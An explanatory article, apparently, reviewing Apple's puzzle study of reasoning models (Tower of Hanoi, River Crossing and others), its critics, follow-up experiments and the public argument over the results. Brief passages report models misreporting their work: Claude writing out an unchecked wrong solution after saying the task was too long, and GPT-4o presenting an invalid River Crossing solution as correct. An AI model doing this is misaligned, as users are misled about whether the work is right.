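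In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in one boat, which can't cross empty. The boat holds two people if there are two or three pairs, and three people if there are more pairs. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. Two pairs can cross in five trips and three pairs in 11.

In Blocks World, lettered blocks start in two stacks beside an empty space, and the player may move only the top block of a stack. The goal is to mix the two stacks into one. With four blocks, for example, A starts under B and C under D, and the final stack must be D, B, C, A from the bottom up. In this puzzle and in River Crossing, the length of the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of pieces.

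### How the researchers ran the test

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart, using two pairs. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on and off. The other was the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3, which share the same underlying model. The researchers chose these models because they could read the reasoning text. They couldn't read the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3-mini, so they measured only its accuracy and how much reasoning it did.

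Each model made 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle, with random sampling so that the attempts differed. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The prompt instructed the models to list every move in a fixed notation, both in the final answer and whenever they considered a possible solution in their reasoning.

A program then picked out the lists and passed them to a simulator, which played the moves in order and checked each against the rules. A solution longer than necessary still counted, but the whole attempt failed if any move was illegal. For the conference version, Shojaee and colleagues say they also filtered out samples that did not follow the requested format.

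A model that solves 11% of puzzles of a given size would fail all 25 attempts about one time in 20. A single score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model can never solve a puzzle of that size, though zeros at several sizes in a row are much harder to explain by luck.

### Accuracy rises with reasoning, then collapses

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds collapsed to scores at or near zero, even when the ordinary models got extra attempts to make up for their shorter answers.

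Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The strongest models still succeeded in more than half of their attempts at towers that need about 100 moves. But almost none of the solutions that Claude tried out in its reasoning were correct for towers of eight disks or more. The other reasoning models also collapsed, each at its own puzzle size. These were R1, o3-mini at its medium and high reasoning settings, and a smaller model that DeepSeek had derived from R1.

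The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, although they were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a built-in limit on how far extra reasoning can help, but the token counts don't show why the models wrote less.

### What the reasoning text contained

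The researchers also checked the solutions Claude wrote while working on the puzzles. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to try wrong solutions first and find the correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution.

In one transcript in the paper, a model immediately found the three-move solution to the two-disk Tower of Hanoi. It then went over the solution six more times, partly because the description of the goal seemed to contain a typo.

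In a second transcript, on River Crossing with two pairs, the model rejected several legal moves because it thought they broke the rules. It then missed a real violation, in which the second actor and agent crossed to join the first actor while the first actor's agent was still on the other bank, and declared the solution correct. The standard prompt for River Crossing includes a valid solution to this same puzzle as an example of the answer format.

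### The recipe does not help

In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, written out step by step like a computer program. They expected this to help, since working out a method should take much more effort than following one. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble both finding a strategy and carrying out its steps.

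Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't improve their results, but this is less surprising than "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests. The puzzle is famous, and in the two-disk transcript the model recites the standard method without being given it. A model that already knows the method gains little from reading it again. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the method isn't enough to produce a long solution without mistakes, but it can't show whether the models could follow a method that was new to them.

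The number of moves isn't the only thing that makes a puzzle hard for a model. Claude often made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in River Crossing. It could write out the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly, yet it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, so the models may not have seen or memorised many examples. If so, memory helped with the Tower of Hanoi, and the puzzles were less free of contamination than the researchers had hoped. But the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule that always gives the next move, whereas in River Crossing the player has to search for a combination of passengers that is safe on both banks.

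### From failed puzzles to "fundamental barriers"

The researchers measured how often a few models could write out a complete, legal list of moves, how much text they produced and where they made their first mistake. Their conclusions are much broader. They write that the findings reveal "fundamental limitations in current models" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The second statement is hedged, but it applies evidence from four puzzles to a whole way of building AI.

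"The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges some limits of its evidence. The puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, most everyday problems don't allow anyone to check every step, and the researchers couldn't look inside the commercial models. The abstract on Apple's page for the paper refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", while the conference version's abstract refers more mildly to questions about the nature of those capabilities.

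A steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has hit a barrier, because a constant error rate per move can also look like a collapse on a graph. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing L moves without a mistake is then p^L, an approximation that Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) apply to the Tower of Hanoi in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the tower in 97% of attempts with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12.

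A small, constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, however. It wouldn't make Claude fail after four moves in one puzzle and 100 in another, or make mistakes come earlier in bigger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 15 disks but got past move 100 with eight. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) later asked OpenAI's o4-mini for one move at a time and supplied the strategy. Its error rate was low throughout the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks. In larger versions of Checker Jumping, it handled most moves easily but got a few wrong more than half the time.

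Whether the limits are fundamental also depends on how later models perform. Utsho and colleagues report abrupt drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle, in tests of models that included the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This is some evidence that the pattern outlasted the models of early 2025. But any solver that makes occasional mistakes will fail once a puzzle is long enough, so the puzzle size at which accuracy collapses matters more than the fact that it does. If each new generation can handle larger puzzles, the limits found in 2025 look more temporary than fundamental.

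## Objections to the puzzle study, Apple's answers and new tests

Critics argued that the collapse came from how Apple's researchers set up the puzzles, and that it showed little about how well the models reason. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply, a short paper that others cite as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen ran the experiments and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

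In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues added an appendix that answers the main criticisms without naming the critics. Other researchers have since run their own tests.

### Did the models run out of room?

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is written as three numbers, for the disk and the two pegs, plus brackets and commas. Lawsen estimates that this takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens, at about 41,000, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks exceed it, at about 82,000.

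Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assume 8 tokens a move and find the same limit. They add that the models use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for reasoning before they answer, and say the limit corresponds to the puzzle sizes at which the models failed in Apple's tests. All three work for the drug company Pfizer but wrote in a personal capacity.

The token limit doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. A model could write out the whole solution five times in its reasoning and use only a fifth of the budget.

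Lawsen's first version explained this gap by assuming that a model writes out the list of moves again at every step of its reasoning, so that the amount of text grows with the square of the number of moves. Seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, and the token budget would run out just where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models go straight to the final list and write it once. Lawsen accepted this and replaced the calculation. Claude Opus's draft had made the correct assumption, and a human reviewer had suggested the mistaken one. Lawsen also corrected an inconsistency between the text, which gave 5 tokens per move, and the formulas, which used 10.

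The revised version argues that models stop early by choice. Its evidence is an output that a Twitter user posted, in which a model breaks off its Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". A grading program would count that as a failure, even if the model could have gone on. Stopping by choice might also explain why the models wrote less as they neared the point of collapse. Khan and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing the models to a person who sensibly gives up after seeing that a puzzle needs thousands of moves.

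Apple's researchers reply that the models went wrong long before they could have reached their output limit. The first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks (another part of the appendix gives 50) and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. The researchers also removed all towers of more than 12 disks from the paper, which in effect accepts the objection for the sizes where it was right.

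This rules out the token limit as an explanation for the failures at eight disks. It is a weaker answer to the claim that models stop by choice. A model that only stopped early would have left a short list of correct moves, but the appendix describes incorrect ones, so stopping can't explain all the failures. The researchers report where the first mistake occurred, but not how many failed attempts contained a mistake and how many ended early without one. Their simulator recorded the type of each failure, so they could publish those counts.

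Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested this objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was brief, so neither a token limit nor a tendency to cut long answers short should have mattered much. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

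They also had two instances of the model take turns, with a shared record of the moves. The results were worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the two instances made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without finishing, which an output limit can't explain.

### Small mistakes in a long solution

A small, constant error rate per move can also produce what looks like a collapse. The shortest solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, so a model that solves it in half of its attempts must get each move right about 99.73% of the time (0.9973^255 ≈ 0.5), or make one mistake in roughly 370 moves. The same model would solve nine disks about 25% of the time. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, and it would solve them about 6% of the time, or once or twice in 25 attempts.

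Khan and colleagues criticise Apple for not comparing its results with a baseline of this kind. Lawsen mentions the same calculation but rejects it because it assumes models can't notice their limits and adapt to them. The two comments therefore disagree about why the models failed. Khan and colleagues also note that Apple's paper gives averages without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences between models are real.

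Apple's researchers answered with a test at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. DeepSeek's R1 failed at eight disks at this setting. With normal random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed only at nine. The researchers concluded that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse and, if anything, had delayed it.

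Testing at temperature zero answers the objection that random sampling caused the failures, but it does little to address the argument about accumulated mistakes. If the most probable token is wrong at one point in the solution, the model will go wrong there every time. The model should also give essentially the same answer on every attempt, so the researchers learn little more from 25 attempts than from one. When fewer than a fifth of a model's random attempts succeed, it is unsurprising that its most probable attempt fails.

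R1's scores with random sampling fit a constant error rate quite well. At a constant error rate, a model that solves 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles should solve about 3% of nine-disk ones, and 25 attempts at nine disks would all fail about 43% of the time. A constant error rate could therefore produce this particular collapse without any special change between eight disks and nine.

The position of Claude's first mistake gives Apple better evidence. In the revised paper, that mistake sometimes came earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Some of this could be luck, because the timing of random mistakes varies a lot. But with ten disks, the first mistake typically came around move 100, which implies about one mistake per 100 moves. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time. It solved that puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must have been higher in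 the bigger puzzles.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a rising error rate doesn't mean the models can't reason. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The models Apple tested followed the correct method for many moves before they went wrong, so on this view they knew the plan but failed to execute it.

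The researchers designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model receives words one at a time and has to keep a running total. If "table" is worth 17 and "cloud" is worth −5, the total after both is 12. All but the smallest models got nearly every first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, lost the correct total within 15 words in more than half of its runs.

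Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers invented records of the earlier steps and varied how many answers were wrong. The more mistakes a record contained, the more often the models went wrong at step 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model continues the text it is given, so mistakes in that text make further mistakes more likely. Very large models were also prone to self-conditioning.

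Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected, which makes it harder to apply this explanation to Apple's results, since Claude and R1 were reasoning models too. However, the Qwen3 models could reason afresh before each short answer, while the models Apple tested had to write hundreds of moves in one list, which may be closer to answering without reasoning. Nobody has tested whether this difference accounts for the early mistakes in Apple's tests.

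Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, xAI's Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. An 18-fold difference between models all released in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models in general were approaching a fundamental barrier.

Large differences like this can come from small differences in reliability. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Models with these two accuracies would score almost the same on a short test.

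Adding up numbers is in one way more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi, where every move depends on the position left by earlier moves. As the researchers acknowledge, the order of the words doesn't matter, so a model can in theory add several groups of them separately and combine the results.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi and solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Most of the team worked at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, a technology services company. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning model.

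The team sent the model a separate request for each move. The request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Software discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the team had noticed that confused reasoning tended to produce such answers. The software repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other.

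Voting greatly raises the chance of finishing without a mistake. If a single answer is wrong one time in 1,000, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without votes. With votes, a wrong answer wins only if it gets three ahead of the right one. The chance of this is about (0.001/0.999)^3, or one in a billion per move, so the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which seems to have been mostly true. When the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. However, one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting.

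The team also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks, so individual positions in a tall tower are evidently no harder than those in a short one. If the same holds for Claude and R1, the higher error rates in Apple's bigger puzzles had to do with writing one long answer. The model has to keep track of the disks itself throughout a growing text that may already contain mistakes.

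The Spanish group's setup helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even though it also worked in short steps. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Apple's prompts with only minor changes, and those prompts don't contain a strategy, so the model had to work out what to do next from a half-finished position. There was also no voting, so a single mistake anywhere could ruin the attempt. Working in short steps makes each answer shorter but doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right.

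For the 20-disk puzzle, people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide up the work, and software kept the record and corrected the mistakes, so it would be an overstatement to say that GPT-4.1-mini solved it. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to study execution separately from insight, and they leave to others the question of whether models really reason.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. In Pushkin and Abbé's test, o4-mini usually got a few Checker Jumping moves wrong, and more votes on those moves could make the wrong answer win more reliably. So the Tower of Hanoi, where mistakes seem random, may be an unusually favourable case for voting.

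### The recipe for Checker Jumping

Giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi hadn't helped them, and critics said this was because the models had already learned it. For the revised paper, Apple's researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and takes fewer moves. Accuracy again hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign of a general weakness in carrying out logical steps.

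The two recipes are very different, however. The one for the Tower of Hanoi leads straight to the solution, while the one for Checker Jumping, which the researchers print in full, is a search by trial and error. It tells the model to try every possible move from the current position, continue from each, and go back when it gets stuck. A model that follows these instructions has to work through all the dead ends as well. The paper says that the model "only needs to execute the prescribed steps", but in Checker Jumping those steps include the search, which is most of the difficulty.

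Even the Tower of Hanoi recipe is awkward to follow by hand. It is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by applying itself to smaller versions, so whoever follows it has to remember a stack of unfinished tasks. Meyerson and colleagues gave their model a strategy that required only the current position and the last move. Apple's experiment would be more informative if it used a recipe like that for both puzzles.

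### Puzzles that nobody can solve

In the most embarrassing objection, Lawsen pointed out that Apple had scored the models as failures for not solving impossible River Crossing puzzles. It was a known mathematical result that six or more pairs can't get across in the three-person boat Apple used.

Apple removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. In the appendix, the researchers write that "further experiments" showed that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, where the "optimal boat capacity" is four, making the puzzles "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They do not acknowledge that the removed puzzles had no solution. Four is the smallest boat capacity that works for six pairs, not the optimal one.

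Apple's researchers have a stronger case when they say that the main finding survives. Most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. Removing the impossible sizes takes away the zeros at the end of the graph but leaves the earlier ones.

Lawsen also wrote that the models received zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but the comment gives no example of a model doing so. Khan and colleagues later asked o4-mini to solve several River Crossing puzzles without tools. It failed on all but trivial ones and sometimes called a solvable puzzle "logically impossible", so the same answer to an unsolvable puzzle would be weak evidence that the model had recognized the problem.

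The Spanish group then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only, with ten trials for each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so at least one reasoning model of 2025 could solve the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four and especially five pairs and a boat for three.

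The fourth seat makes the puzzle easy, even with 100 pairs instead of five. Two whole pairs can cross together, and one of them can bring the boat back for the next. Every actor is always beside their own agent, so the rule about other people's agents is never broken. The solver repeats this until everyone is across, which takes 2N − 3 trips for N pairs, or 197 trips for 100. With three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat, so some actors and agents have to travel separately, and the solver must search for combinations that are safe on both banks.

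The 100-pair result is therefore weak evidence about planning. It does show that a model can write out nearly 200 correct steps when each follows the same simple pattern, which further suggests that length alone doesn't cause the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute Apple's River Crossing failures to unsolvable puzzles, because models also failed on solvable puzzles with three pairs. They also contradict themselves by giving a rule under which puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, then describing those puzzles as having many.

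Lawsen raised a related complaint about Blocks World. The original prompt specified the "minimum sequence of moves", although the grading program accepted any valid solution. Finding a reasonably short solution is fairly quick, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. A model that followed the instruction could have wasted much of its effort on a harder problem than the one it was graded on. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", though its description of the puzzle still gives the fewest moves as the objective. The appendix of answers doesn't cover this complaint. Nobody seems to have measured how much "minimum" affected the scores.

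### A short program instead of a long list

If the difficulty lies in writing out thousands of moves, a model could still write a program that produces them. Lawsen asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all wrote the function with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens.

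The comment doesn't give the number of trials or the scores. Lawsen says in a footnote that the budget was too small for a statistically strong sample and leaves a full test to future work. Even so, the result is easy to believe. Lawsen takes it as proof that the models' reasoning is intact once they no longer have to list every move, and asks whether Apple's test can distinguish "reasoning from typing".

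This wouldn't have been much more convincing with a larger sample. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginners, only a few lines long, and the same for any number of disks. A model that has memorised it can solve 15 disks as easily as three. Shojaee and colleagues argue in their appendix that standard programs for all their puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting the models use tools would reveal nothing about how well they understand the problem.

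They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to do integrals by hand in an exam when software could do them. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who produces fluent Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. They ask how a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps by itself could be trusted to write complex programs.

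The exam comparison is only partly fair, because a teacher testing understanding wouldn't ask for 1,023 near-identical steps and fail a student for one slip. A student who explains the method and gets the first 100 moves right has shown that they understand the Tower of Hanoi, even if they make a mistake at move 101, but not that they can be relied on to finish. Apple's test therefore measures reliability over a long solution well, but understanding rather badly. Lawsen's test could pass a model that doesn't understand the puzzle, since the model might produce a correct program from memory.

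Apple's last argument is a prediction, and Khan and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence against it. They let o4-mini and GPT-4o, an ordinary model, write and run Python programs. Both models solved River Crossing with up to five pairs, including the five-pair puzzle with a three-person boat that o4-mini had failed without tools. They usually used a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one trip, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

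With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many positions for such a search. GPT-4o made up a plausible method, ran it and presented an invalid solution without detecting the error. o4-mini's first method was also wrong, but it had written a simulation to check its work. When the simulation showed that the method failed, the model switched to keeping the pairs together, which solves the puzzle. Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple found an "agentic gap", meaning that the models can reason but lack the means to act on their reasoning. They propose testing models both with and without tools and reporting both results.

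That proposal seems right, and o4-mini's recovery is more impressive than a textbook program because the model found and fixed its own mistake. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from a few conversations with no count of how often each model succeeds. Khan and colleagues had criticised Apple for omitting confidence intervals, though Apple at least made 25 attempts at every puzzle size.

Good results with tools also don't prove that a model could do the work without them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested this with two small Qwen3 reasoning models on a different kind of long problem. After the models had benefited from running code, the researchers switched it off for the next step but left the whole history in view. In 500 trials per attempt, the models got that step right between 0 and 0.4% of the time, no better than guessing among 220 options,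 and further attempts didn't help. This supports Apple's view that a model has different abilities with and without tools, but it doesn't settle which abilities people should care about. Someone who wants to know what a model can do at work will usually want the result with tools.

### Which objections held

Lawsen was right that some puzzles were unsolvable, but the results changed little after Apple removed them. The token limit was a problem only for towers of 13 or more disks. Some failures may have occurred because models stopped early, but that doesn't explain the illegal moves or Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in short steps.

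The argument about accumulated mistakes weakened Apple's conclusion most. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the data, but the later experiments suggest that much of the trouble in the Tower of Hanoi came from carrying out a known method in one long answer. That is a weakness, and Apple's researchers deserve credit for measuring it, but it is much less than a "fundamental barrier" to reasoning. Their case is stronger for River Crossing and Checker Jumping, where models failed within a few moves, so neither the length of the answer nor a small error rate can explain the failures.

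Most of this evidence concerns models from 2025. None of the follow-up studies repeats Apple's full set of puzzles on the frontier models of late 2026. A good rerun would include a puzzle with newly invented rules, so that no model could have memorised the method or the program. It would test each model with and without tools, and count answers that contain an illegal move separately from those that stop before finishing.

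## How readers used motives and methods in arguing over Apple's papers

Other researchers needed months to test the main objections to the puzzle study, but many readers had picked a side within days. Some argued about its methods, some argued about what Apple stood to gain, and others relied mostly on what they already believed about language models.

Readers' reasons are recorded in blog posts, news articles and comment threads, which are a poor sample of readers. People with strong opinions write more than people with mild ones, and journalists quote the most outspoken of them. A stated reason may also not be the real one, since someone who distrusts Apple can cite token limits because that sounds more respectable. These sources are therefore weak evidence of what persuaded readers, though they are a good record of which arguments people thought worth making in public.

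Some of the early reactions went further than the studies. After GSM-Symbolic came out, Brodsky wrote on IBM's website, in *AI's mathematical mirage*, that most of the models did "significantly worse" on the new material, and named OpenAI's GPT-4 as the industry leader among them. But GPT-4o, one of the four OpenAI models in the study, hardly declined when the names and numbers changed, though it did much worse with distractors. After the puzzle study came out in June 2025, Ruben Hassid, who created an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all", according to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* Apple's paper reports limits on the models' reasoning but doesn't claim to prove that they never reason.

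### Marcus's case for the puzzle study

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is a prominent capability sceptic. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he treats the puzzle study as confirming his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks cope with cases like those in their training data and tend to break down on cases unlike them. Claude solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk one almost never, although Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. Marcus also warns that someone who sees a model solve the four-disk puzzle may wrongly conclude that it has a general method and then rely on it where it fails. He doubts that language models are a direct route to AGI, but expects them to stay useful for programming and brainstorming for at least a decade.

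Marcus himself raises the objection that many people also fail at eight disks. He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks without mistakes, so AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, had given him a different answer, writing that the models failed even when they were given the method, so "their process is not logical and intelligent".

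Marcus is setting a standard for a future AGI, and a model could fall short of it and still reason. Mirzadeh is making a claim about how the models work, based on an experiment that gave them a solution procedure they probably already knew. The Guardian then ran a version of Marcus's essay under a headline about "puzzles a child can do". Claude could also solve the small Tower of Hanoi puzzles that a patient child can solve. Apple's researchers had not tested people on any of the puzzles, and they had not replied to a VentureBeat reporter's question about this by the time the article came out.

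By Marcus's count, more than 150,000 people read the first essay. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he then responded to the rebuttals he had seen. He was right that the token limit couldn't explain the failures at eight disks. Some suggested that bigger models might do better, and he replied that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem, so users have to test everything. That is a fair practical worry even if each new generation can handle larger puzzles.

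He also mocked critics who said both that the paper was wrong and that everyone already knew its results. But the two views are consistent if critics mean that models were already known to make mistakes in long calculations, and that Apple drew the wrong conclusion from this.

### Chan's reply

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, takes roughly that view. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) spends about 4,000 words on the paper and Marcus's use of it. He calls the work sloppy and its claims too strong, though no more so than in the average submission to a machine-learning conference.

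Chan also reran part of the study. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then wrote out a wrong solution without working through it. Chan thinks this shows good judgment because the model recognized its limits and looked for another way. But a model with good judgment would have stopped after giving the method instead of making up an answer. Claude's accuracy had also collapsed at eight disks, before this behavior began.

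Chan's main argument would hold even if the study had no faults. He says that if language models could never carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, it still wouldn't follow that they can't reason. He couldn't write out 1,023 moves correctly either, and would write a short program instead. He adds that people catch balls without solving equations, by using rules of thumb that have worked before. He wants to know how well a model's rules of thumb carry over to problems that matter, and he can't learn that from four puzzles.

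Marcus and Chan agree that the models often fail to write out the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle but can, at least sometimes, write a program that does it. Chan concludes that people should judge the whole system, since chatbots already come with tools for running code. Marcus takes the same result as support for his long-held view that AI needs conventional programs alongside neural networks. Running the puzzle again would not settle their disagreement, which is about what general intelligence requires.

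Chan says he would change his mind about fundamental limits if he saw a mathematical proof or a strong trend in the data, an explanation of why the limit matters for what models already do well, and a reason to think that researchers won't overcome it. This standard is reasonable for a claim about fundamental limits, but it would be too high for the narrower finding that certain models fail on certain puzzles.

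Chan also reported evidence against his own side. The models seemed to do much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he called the characters "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", the puzzle's usual names, than when he called them "actors and agents". The models were probably reproducing a solution from their training data, and Chan calls this the best case for Apple's view.

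One of Chan's readers questioned his claim that the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. Apple's appendix mentioned the three-person boat only for up to five pairs, so the researchers might have used a larger one for larger groups. Chan conceded that this was the more natural reading of the appendix, and that if it was right, the paper was a bit better than he had said. However, the main text specified a three-person boat, and Apple later removed those puzzles without claiming it had used a larger one.

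### What people already believed

Both men judged the study partly by the history of similar claims. Marcus sees it as "converging evidence" alongside decades of earlier failures, some of which he documented himself. Chan sees it as the latest in about 60 years of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits, and recommends modest expectations even before looking at the details. He points out that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020.

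Marcus lists weaknesses that have persisted, while Chan lists limits that later models overcame. It is sensible to demand more evidence for a kind of claim that has often failed, but a reader who starts from either list can judge Apple's paper without learning anything about the puzzles.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short post about Marcus's essay, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) says that he skimmed Apple's paper and had seen enough good rebuttals not to dig further. He thought the paper's title had attracted people who consider language models over-hyped junk. He also wrote that he wasn't surprised Marcus found the rebuttals unconvincing after calling the paper a knockout blow. Marcus's earlier praise may explain why he was unconvinced, but it doesn't show that any of his seven answers to the rebuttals is wrong.

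Willison disagreed mainly about which question matters. He didn't care whether language models would lead to AGI, only whether they were useful once people understood their limits, and he already found them useful whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he could accept that the models were somewhat useful and still challenge claims that AGI was imminent. These positions are compatible. Someone choosing a programming assistant can mostly ignore the results on the eight-disk puzzle, unless the work involves long procedures that the model has to carry out by itself.

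### Was Apple excusing its own products?

An X user quoted by VentureBeat suggested that Apple had fallen behind OpenAI and Google and was trying to lower expectations. Fudzilla (2025) said that the paper appeared just as Apple had to explain why it was the only major technology company that could not develop a working AI product. A reader who repeated the theory in a comment on one of Marcus's essays admitted that it was close to a conspiracy theory.

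Apple had a reason to welcome bad news about its rivals' models. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* (2025), in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Apple had indefinitely delayed a promised upgrade to its assistant Siri and faced a class-action lawsuit over the lack of advanced AI features in new iPhones. Human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to Apple's larger model in every comparison Apple reported. Google makes frontier models and also competes with Apple in phones through Android. The timing also looked suspicious, since the paper came out just before Apple's annual developer conference.

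But Apple was a partner of these companies as well as a rival. In June 2024, Apple and OpenAI had announced that Siri would be able to pass users' requests to ChatGPT, so Apple had some reason to want the public to think well of OpenAI's models. At about the time the puzzle paper spread, Apple was also promoting its own updated language models and a way for app developers to use them, and a study of what language models can't do was unlikely to help with that. Four of the six researchers had worked on GSM-Symbolic eight months earlier, so they had not taken up the subject for the sake of the conference. Apple could still have timed the release for the conference, but these critics offered no evidence that it did.

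A commercial motive could affect the choice of puzzles, the title or the strength of the conclusions, but it couldn't make Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fail at eight disks when a group at the Spanish National Research Council tested it. Motive more plausibly explains the sweeping conclusions. But if Chan is right that Apple's paper overclaimed no more than the average machine-learning paper, ordinary academic habits would explain them just as well, since most academics don't have Apple's commercial motive.

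Other critics dismissed the paper because an intern had written it. Its first author, Parshin Shojaee, was an intern at Apple. Marcus rightly objected that this attacked the person, when only the quality of the work matters. But most of his answer was also about credentials. He pointed out that Shojaee was a promising doctoral student, that Mirzadeh shared lead authorship, that four of the six authors had doctorates, and that one of them was the distinguished researcher Samy Bengio.

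Apple's critics were not the only people who questioned motives. Marcus accused AI enthusiasts of sharing a bad rebuttal to "save face". Chan thought that if anyone deserved special blame, it was the people who promoted the paper for its headline result or "because it fit their narrative".

### A joke by C. Opus

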